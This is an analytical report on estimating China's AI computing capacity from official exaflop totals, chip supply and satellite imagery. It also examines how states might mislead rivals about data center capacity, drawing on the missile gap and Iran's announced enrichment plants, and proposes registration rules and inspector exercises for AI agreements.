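The Chinese government publishes national computing totals in exaflops, or units of 10¹⁸ operations per second. According to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), the industry ministry's total for "intelligent", or AI, computing reached 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. Neither Lin and Zhang nor Xinhua gives the number format, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. This matters because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

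Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the H100's 16-bit speed as 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use the 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion. The June total therefore converts in two ways:

- If it counts 16-bit operations: 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = 2.2 million H100s
- If it counts 8-bit operations: 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) = 1.1 million H100s

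An analyst who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two, even if every data center exists and has reported its chips correctly.

Chips with the same total exaflops can also differ in practical performance. At 16 bits, 2,185 exaflops could be 2.9 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips or 5.8 million of the older 910B. On paper, a 910C has 76% of the speed of an H100, but Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests in which it reached about 60%. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of an H100's computing power, yet it may be better than an H100 at running finished models because it has so much memory bandwidth.

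A correct total doesn't show whether the chips are in one place, which matters for training large models. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* gives a more recent total of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September and reports 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Those 52 are about a tenth of the number of AI computing centers the government counted in June.

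Government totals don't always match. Huxiu gives 2,450 exaflops for June 2026, 12% more than the industry ministry's figure. It appears to attribute this total to the National Data Administration. Huxiu mentions the total in the same sentence as the nearly 400 projects still under construction or planned, so it isn't clear whether the total includes their capacity.

Operators supply at least some of the underlying data. In the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), the city asked companies to use the ministry's online system to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks. For the previous survey, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) sent separate forms for centers in use, under construction and planned. The government therefore collects the breakdown that outside analysts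 need most, even though the national exaflop totals don't show it.

Electricity use is a better check on whether equipment is running. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024) reports that 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 17 GW. A standard rack is defined as 2.5 kW, so these racks were designed for about 20 GW of IT power. The 17 GW probably includes cooling, so the computers used less. But these figures cover all data centers, and most of the racks probably held ordinary servers.

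Chinese reports also mix planned and operational capacity when they use gigawatts. Huxiu writes that capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, grew more than tenfold, from 1.2 GW in 2025 to 12.5 GW in June 2026, but the first figure covers only online capacity, while the second includes planned sites. Operational capacity could have grown anywhere from not at all to tenfold. Similarly, Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the Envision Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab entered operation in August, but gives only its planned total of 2 GW.

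### Xinjiang: 115,000 chips on paper

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. It found the plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centers. The Decoder reports that about 70% of the capacity was planned for one government-backed complex near Yiwu, a county on the edge of the Gobi Desert. One developer, the energy company Nyocor, planned to start with 250 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to the AI company Infinigence. The United States had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, and the documents didn't explain how the developers would get them.

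On the ground, the reporters confirmed a data center construction site outside Yiwu, which was good evidence of building work but not that any restricted chips had arrived. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that US officials doubted China could get that many chips, and that Nvidia said smuggled chips were no basis for a large, efficient data center. The headline of the Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* described the chips as already obtained, although the article questioned whether China could get them.

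The officials' doubts were reasonable but don't prove that the plans were empty. ChinaTalk cites a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 (90% range: 17,500 to 780,000). At the median, the Xinjiang projects would have needed most of a year's smuggled supply. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but gave no locations. A tracker should therefore list the Yiwu complex as under construction in 2025, with an unknown number of chips.

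### Horinger: 81,000 counted from the air

Huawei's Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, has about as much computing capacity as was planned for Yiwu in the documents. Yiwu was to get 70% of 115,000 chips, or about 80,000, and each H100 or H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. For Horinger, however, Epoch had seven high-resolution satellite images and had tracked the campus building by building. Its estimate rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August.

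Epoch assumes that Huawei's buildings are 76% full, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding Horinger New Area, and multiplies each building's chip capacity by that figure. Outsiders cannot see whether the buildings match that average. The campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if they were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

A gigawatt in China may also contain less computing capacity than a gigawatt in Texas. Horinger, which Epoch thinks uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at OpenAI's Abilene campus. An analyst who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger's 170 MW would get 210,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times Epoch's estimate.

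Epoch projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028, excluding the unconfirmed expansion to 50 buildings. The three buildings operating in August averaged 27,000 H100-equivalents each. At that average, 50 buildings would have 1.35 million, about three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China.

### Counting by chips and by sites

ChinaTalk based its national estimate on chip supply, adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

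| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on the computing that Chinese AI models need, also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

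ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding rented chips so that it can be compared with sites, is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The official total is the closest thing to a national count of sites, assuming it is compiled from operators' reports. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* puts that total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. This converts to 1.6 million H100s if the government counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, which suggests the official total counts 16-bit operations. But the match could be a coincidence, since operators have good reason not to report smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's estimate falls to about 1.4 million without them.

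Satellite analysts are much further from a full count. Holding 1.8 million H100-equivalents would take 22 campuses the size of Horinger. Foreign analysts can find few Chinese permits, so they have less help locating sites there than in the United States.

A list of AI clusters can include projects that were never built and also miss clusters that exist. Suppose a country has 20 large AI clusters. An analyst has confirmed 8 of them and has investment documents for 15 other projects, of which only 3 were built. If the analyst lists everything, the total is 23, close to the true number, but 12 of the listed projects don't exist and 9 real clusters are missing. Listing only the confirmed sites avoids false entries but makes the total 60% too low. The missing clusters may also be the most important ones, because a company that uses smuggled chips has a reason to stay out of public records.

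Chips rented abroad cause a different error, double counting. A cluster in Malaysia that serves the Chinese company ByteDance belongs to Malaysia in a count by site and to China in a count by user, so adding national totals that use different methods can count it twice. The rented share is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates 36% and the advisory firm Hutong Research about 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

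New US rules that took effect on November 19, 2026 bar data centers outside the United States from selling significant computing power to Chinese customers without a license. If the rules work, Chinese companies could lose access to as many as a million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and satellite images of China would not show the loss.

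## Could a state use the noise to mislead other states?

A government could use the confusion created by overstated computing capacity to mislead a rival, or to break an agreement that limits AI development. Local officials in China and American developers already overstate capacity for other reasons. The officials do it because it helps them in performance reviews, and the developers do it to find tenants and lenders.

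*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study written at the US Naval Postgraduate School for the CIA, defines deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". According to the study, a deceiver must make the target believe something false, get it to act on that belief, and benefit from the action. A state would therefore gain little from a fake data center if a rival believed in it but did nothing in response.

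### Confusion or a wrong answer

Daniel and Herbig distinguish two variants of deception, one of which, ambiguity-increasing deception, leaves the target unsure what to believe. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies' Plan Bodyguard simulated threats to invade Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean, and western and southern France. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others, but together the threats helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when they were needed in France. According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019), commanders can hope that deception will make the enemy put off a decision, leave it unable to act at all, or lead it to send its forces to the wrong places.

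Misleading deception makes the target confident in one wrong answer. Germany could not hide the troops it massed on the Soviet border in 1941, so it passed them off as part of an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack. The deception left him "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", in the words of the historian Barton Whaley, quoted by Daniel and colleagues.

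Misleading a target is more useful than confusing it, but harder, because a careful commander prepares for several possibilities. A target that resists the deception or delays its decision may only end up confused. The Allies spent months persuading Germany that the main landing would come at Calais, yet the Germans still spread their forces from Belgium to Cherbourg. The effort was worthwhile, however, because strong German units waited around Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings.

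### What a state might want others to believe

A state that wants to seem stronger needs its rival to settle on an estimate that is too high. Suppose it operates 2 GW of AI data centers and announces another 20 GW for the next two years, but plans to build only 3 GW of that. A rival that counts every announcement will expect 22 GW instead of 5. But a rival that discounts the announcements, and can't decide whether to count 10% or 50% of them, will expect between 4 and 12 GW, so the announcements have made it less certain without misleading it.

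A state could seem weaker by reporting that a campus has been delayed or canceled and then finishing it under another company's name. Analysts would have no particular reason to doubt a reported delay, because real projects are often late. The state could also describe an AI data center as an ordinary cloud facility or a cryptocurrency mine. A state that has signed a limit on computing capacity has the most to gain from hiding capacity in these ways.

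To hide a real site among many doubtful ones, a state only needs to keep its rival unsure which one is real, even if the rival knows that one of them is. Faking delays would also help. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the British threatened other Mediterranean targets and then simulated two postponements of the fake invasions. Later German testimony suggests that the Germans were confused about both the place and the date.

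None of the misleading claims described in earlier sections is a documented case of a state deceiving another state about its AI capacity. The claim about finished steel structures at Ajman most resembles one, but it came from a company with customers and investors to impress. The Federation of American Scientists gives three possible reasons why announcements like this are inaccurate: changed plans, unscheduled delays and intentional obfuscation. Satellite images can't distinguish between them. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since a successful deception would look like an ordinary bad estimate. Weapons programs offer better evidence of what happens when a state exaggerates.

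### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later a rocket of the same type launched the Sputnik satellite. Over the next few years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly claimed that his country was producing missiles "like sausages". In November 1959 he told Soviet journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. This figure did not separate intercontinental missiles from shorter-range ones.

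American analysts had U-2 spy plane photographs of only a small part of the Soviet Union, so they estimated what Soviet industry could build. NIE 11-5-58, a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies from August 1958, said the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" that such forecasts implied.

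The missile gap disappeared once the United States had satellite photographs. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 Soviet launchers, although the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. In September, NIE 11-8/1-61 cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians usually put the true number at about four, so even the corrected estimate was two to six times the true number. The Soviet Union had decided not to deploy its first missile in large numbers because it was expensive and clumsy to launch.

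Khrushchev's false claims about Soviet missiles misled the United States for about four years, but they were not the only reason US forecasts were too high. The forecasts started from what Soviet factories could produce, which is a little like assuming that every announced data center campus will be built. The US Air Force also had its own reasons to prefer high numbers.

The bluff also turned out badly for Khrushchev. The United States greatly expanded its missile force, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the American force was stronger. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for the weakness his claims had hidden.

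### Iran's ten enrichment plants

Iran's case is closer to the data center problem, because it concerned construction sites and inspectors asked about them in writing. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already monitored Iran's main plant at Natanz. In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building another at Fordow, near Qom. A 2009 IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, noted that satellite images showed construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

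The agency's board rebuked Iran on November 27, and two days later Iran said it would build ten more plants. According to The Washington Times (2009), Iran planned to hide them deep in mountains, and an Iranian statement called the decision "a firm reply" to the rebuke. The government's decree, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), ordered the country's atomic energy organization to start building five plants within two months and propose locations for the other five. The organization's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, told reporters that the first five locations had already been decided, according to Middle East Economic Survey's *IAEO Chief Says Iran Plans 10 More Uranium Enrichment Facilities* (2009). He said more plants would give the program a better chance of surviving air attacks.

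President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that Iran needed 500,000 new centrifuges, according to MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) recorded that two months later Natanz, Iran's main plant, had 8,610 centrifuges installed, of which 3,772 were being fed with uranium. The goal was 58 times the number installed and 133 times the number in use.

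The inspectors spent four years trying to find out whether the ten plants existed. The dates below come from the 2010 report and three later IAEA documents: *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), *Joint Statement on a Framework for Cooperation* (2013) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014).

| Date | Inspectors | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2009 | Ask whether Iran has decided to build any other undeclared facility | Replies on December 2 that it will report facilities as its agreement requires |
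| December 2, 2009 | Ask whether the reports about ten plants are correct, and for designs and schedules | Replies on December 17 that it will provide information "if necessary" |
| August 2010 | | An Iranian news agency reports that Iran has chosen all ten locations |
| August 2011 | | The new head of the atomic energy organization reportedly says that Iran needs no new plants for two years |
| November 2011 | Report that they still have no substantive answer | |
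| November 2013 | | Agrees to clarify the announcement within three months |
| January 18, 2014 | | Says it has begun choosing five sites but has not finalized them |

Iran's last answer, in 2014, was that it had not chosen any sites, which contradicts the earlier claims. Salehi said in 2009 that five locations had been decided, and Iranian media reported in 2010 that all ten had been. Work on one plant was due to start around March 2011.

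By February 2014, the main plant at Natanz had 16,428 centrifuges, about 3% of Ahmadinejad's target. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) counts four declared enrichment plants in Iran, three of which existed or were under construction when Iran announced the ten. The fourth is in Isfahan, and it is unclear whether it has anything to do with the 2009 plan. Iran declared it in June 2025, just before Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that inspectors had never had access to it and did not know whether it was operating. That June, they still did not know its exact location.

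The 2009 announcement may not have been a deception. The timing suggests a political gesture, though Iran may also have had a real plan that it later dropped. Inspectors could not rule out the ten plants, but the announcement did not distort their count of centrifuges at Natanz, because they could go there and look. An announcement can distort a count based on access much less than one based on guesses about industrial capacity, which is what the Americans had in 1958.

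### How paper projects dilute a good test

Doubtful sites can make an accurate test much less useful. Suppose a country has 10 real, undeclared AI data centers, and inspectors have a list of possible locations and a test that catches 95% of the real sites but wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | 10 real sites among 20 | 10 real sites among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 0.5 | 9.5 |
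| Chance that a flagged site is real | 95% | 50% |
| Real sites missed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 180 extra entries nearly double the number of flagged sites, from 10 to 19, though they don't cause the test to miss any more real sites. If the inspectors can visit only ten places, they will find 9.5 real data centers on average with the short list and 5 with the long one. Each wasted visit also gives the country a chance to complain of harassment.

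Inspectors might respond by demanding stronger evidence before they flag a site. If the stricter test flags only 1% of the false sites but catches only 80% of the real ones, the long list gives 8 real sites and about 2 false alarms. That is far fewer false alarms than before, but the inspectors now miss 2 real sites instead of 0.5. The paper projects have therefore helped to hide real sites, because the inspectors changed the test to cope with them.

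A better response is to apply a second test to the 19 flagged sites. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first's, about 9 real sites and 0.5 false alarms remain. The chance that a flagged site is real returns to 95%, though the two tests together miss about one real site. Independence is difficult to achieve. Counting cooling units in a second satellite image adds little to counting them in the first, since a decoy with cooling units would pass both times. Measuring how much power the site draws would be a more independent check.

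### Why a press release makes a poor decoy

If the 190 false sites are only announcements, the example overstates the deceiver's advantage. One recent image of bare ground shows that a site has no computing capacity now. It also shows that the site won't have much for several months, since even the fastest gigawatt campuses take about a year to build. At $3,000 an image, checking 190 known locations would cost $570,000. An analyst could start with free low-resolution images, which are good enough to show that nobody has cleared the land, and pay only for images of the doubtful sites.

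A decoy that survives this check has to be physical. A finished 100 MW data center without computers costs about $1.2 billion by Epoch AI's figures, so 180 of them would cost about $216 billion. A state could clear land and pour foundations for far less, but these decoys would stop working after a year or so if no building followed. Ordinary data centers would be better decoys, because they have real cooling and power equipment and earn money. In 2023, China's data centers of all kinds used roughly 70 to 80 times as much power as Huawei's Horinger campus probably needs with cooling included, so a state trying to hide an AI cluster there might not need to build decoys.

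A hidden data center still needs chips and electricity. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can try to trace them from the factory. Deliveries would help distinguish a real campus, which needs tens of thousands of chips, from a fake one, which receives none. A real site also needs a substation or on-site generators, and it must release heat even if the computers are underground. States can also look for these signs with national technical means (their own satellites and other remote sensors), which may detect more than commercial sensors.

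However, chip records are not precise enough to expose every hidden site. The high end of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips in China exceeds the low end by enough chips to fill 14 campuses the size of Horinger. An analyst with only this estimate could not rule out one more campus of that size.

Checking a project with images also requires knowing its location. Iran never gave inspectors the sites of the ten plants it had announced, so no photograph of bare ground could show that they hadn't been built. The developer of Data City in Texas hasn't disclosed the project's site either. A tracker can leave such a project out of its forecast, but an inspector who has to show that nothing is hidden can't rule it out so easily.

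Deceiving other states with a fake data center program would probably be harder than deceiving an enemy in wartime. Daniel and colleagues conclude that military deception almost always benefits those who attempt it, but the wartime deceptions described above had to last only until an attack succeeded, and the target could not photograph the whole battlefield every few days. A fake data center program would have to fool observers who photograph the sites repeatedly for a year or more. Belief in the missile gap did last for years, but it ended soon after the photographs arrived.

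### A real project that nobody believes in

The corrections that improve forecasts could help a state hide a real site. Suppose analysts know of 100 projects by unknown developers, each of 300 MW, and correctly expect 10% of them to open. Their forecast of 3 GW is accurate. If a government secretly finances one of the ten that will open, analysts still count it as 30 MW, the same as each project that won't. The total is still accurate for investors, but the forecast doesn't help an inspector find that campus. The inspector may even be less likely to look there because its developer has no track record.

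Richards Heuer, who wrote the chapter on psychology in the 1980 study, argues that a deception is extremely hard to escape when it fits what the target already believes. Even a target that knows it may be deceived tends to favor its first hypothesis. The belief that unknown developers rarely build anything is useful to a deceiver because it is usually true. A state could exploit it without inventing any evidence, by choosing an obscure company, letting it make an implausible announcement, and waiting for analysts to dismiss the project.

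A company's name is weak evidence, as Meta's Wildcat LLC and the newcomer DataOne showed. A state can also supply money that no outside lender would and approve its own permits, so a project that looks commercially hopeless may still go ahead. Inspectors should therefore use a developer's record only to decide which sites to check first, never to exclude a site. Checking the ground once or twice a year would catch an obscure project after construction had started.

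A false cancellation can mislead trackers in a similar way. A tracker that deletes a project when its developer cancels it will stop buying images of the site. The developer, or a new company, can then build there without the tracker watching. Trackers would have lost sight of the Abilene expansion this way if Microsoft had kept its lease secret.

### The cost of seeming stronger

Of the three aims, seeming stronger is most likely to harm the state that attempts it. An inflated claim about AI capacity has to attract attention, and a rival government that believed it might speed up its own program or tighten its controls on chip exports, which would leave the deceiver further behind than before. This is an inference from the missile gap, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to AI data centers. A state that exaggerates modestly may still benefit somewhat, for example by attracting investment,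 before anyone reacts.

A state that pads its list of AI sites for years also loses credibility, and will find it hard to convince others when it later submits an honest list. The Federation of American Scientists notes that comparing Khazna's claim with the images helps analysts judge the company's future announcements. The same applies to governments, with higher stakes. After Iran declared Fordow late, inspectors wrote that the declaration reduced their confidence that Iran had no other hidden facilities.

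A state that appears weaker than it is is less likely to provoke a rival than one that exaggerates its strength, and a state that hides one site among many may never have to make a false statement. If states do try to deceive each other about AI capacity, they seem more likely to use these methods than to exaggerate, at least once an agreement limits what they may build.

### When must a state declare a planned site?

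Published work on AI agreements, including that of Baker and colleagues, already relies on declarations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one of several layers of verification. The rules suggested below for planned data centers are inferred from the nuclear case and were not proposed in those studies.

A nuclear inspection provision called Code 3.1 sets when a state must give inspectors the design of a new facility. The original version normally required it at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version requires the first design information as soon as the state decides to build the facility or authorizes its construction, and more details during design, construction and testing.

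Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it was suspending it. The IAEA replied that neither side can change such an arrangement alone and that the agreement contains no way to suspend it. Whether Iran declared its Fordow plant on time depended on which rule applied. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so its declaration in September 2009 came at least nine months before the old rule's deadline. Under the modified rule it was about two years late, even if Iran decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it claimed. Other governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran agreed that the modified rule applied.

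The same disagreement affected the ten plants. Soon after the announcement, Reuters reported that Iran would give inspectors only the bare minimum of information, under the older rule. If the older rule applied, Iran could announce ten plants publicly without having to tell inspectors anything about them until shortly before uranium arrived. Iran later returned to the modified rule but stopped applying it again in February 2021. As of June 2026, the IAEA had received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran had publicly announced, and Iran was the only country with significant nuclear activities not applying the modified rule.

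For data centers, the natural equivalent of the arrival of nuclear material is the arrival of chips. Notice given 180 days before the chips arrive would come far too late. If a campus takes one to two years to build, inspectors would hear about it 6 to 18 months after construction began. By then the building might already be finished, and they could have learned as much from satellite images.

Requiring notice at the moment of decision causes the opposite problem. American developers often announce campuses or apply for power in several places before they decide to build. If the government had to declare all of these projects, inspectors would receive the long list from the example above. A decision is also hard to date. Iran and its critics disagreed about whether it had decided on Fordow in 2006 or 2007, and images could not settle the dispute because they cannot show when a decision was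 made.

A better rule would require a state to register a large site in two steps. The state would submit the site's location, owner and planned size when the developer orders chips or major power equipment, or when anyone begins to clear the land, whichever comes first. It would submit the full design before the foundations go in. Inspectors can photograph cleared land and may be able to check an equipment order against the supplier's records, so a state would find it harder to dispute when registration was due. The rule would also leave out nearly all speculative projects, which rarely get as far as ordering equipment or clearing land.

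### Changes and cancellations

A register of planned sites goes out of date quickly if states have to add new sites but don't have to update old entries. Nothing forced Iran to confirm, revise or withdraw its announcement of ten plants, so their status remained an open question until 2014, when it was answered in a few lines.

An agreement could require states to report within, say, 30 days whenever a registered site's owner changes, its opening date moves by more than six months, or its planned capacity changes by more than a fifth. When asked about a public announcement, a state would also have to say whether the project has a site and whether anyone has authorized construction. "We don't know of any such project" would be a useful answer, because inspectors could hold the state to it later.

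Canceled sites should stay on the list for a couple of years, marked as canceled, and inspectors should keep checking them occasionally. Taking four images a year of each of 50 canceled sites, at $3,000 per image, would cost only $600,000 a year.

A state could still try to overwhelm the inspectors by registering sites it doesn't plan to build. If the agreement limits total capacity, registered sites could count toward the limit. A country allowed 10 GW that registered 5 GW of fake sites would then have only 5 GW left for real ones. But honest countries would also lose part of their allowance to projects that fall through, and every country would have a stronger reason not to register real sites. The rule would therefore help only if images and chip records were good enough to detect unregistered sites.

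Reporting rules do little against a state that stops following them, as Iran did twice. An agreement on AI should at least specify whether a party may suspend its reporting duties and how the others may respond. If a state stopped reporting, inspectors would still have their images but would lose the statements to compare them with.

### Trial exercises

Governments could test how well inspectors recognize phantom projects before relying on their findings. An exercise could use a list of data center projects from a past date, such as the end of 2024, whose outcomes can now be checked. Analysts would see only the permits, announcements and images available by that date, and predict which sites would be operating two years later. A separate group would score the predictions against what developers built. SynMax has run a similar test, but only on its own forecasts.

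Analysts who do well on a list of 10 real sites and 10 unbuilt ones could still waste half of their inspections on a list of 200 with only 10 real sites. An exercise should therefore include a long list with few real sites, and report false alarms and missed sites separately. A single accuracy score would be useless, because an analyst who declared all 200 sites unbuilt would be right 95% of the time but miss every real site.

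The list also has to be long because an analyst can get a perfect score on a short one by chance. An analyst who wrongly flags 5% of unbuilt sites has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. It takes 59 unbuilt sites without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. Real sites are harder to supply in such numbers. With only 10, an analyst who catches 80% of real sites will still find all 10 about once in nine attempts.

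The exercise would have to leave out well-known campuses like Abilene, since analysts would remember what happened to them. It would also be too easy if it used only ordinary commercial failures, whose developers were not trying to fool an inspector. In some rounds, a second team should add false evidence to the file, such as invented companies, forged permits and fake delays. Comparing scores with and without the second team would give a first measurement of how much deliberate deception adds to the ordinary confusion.
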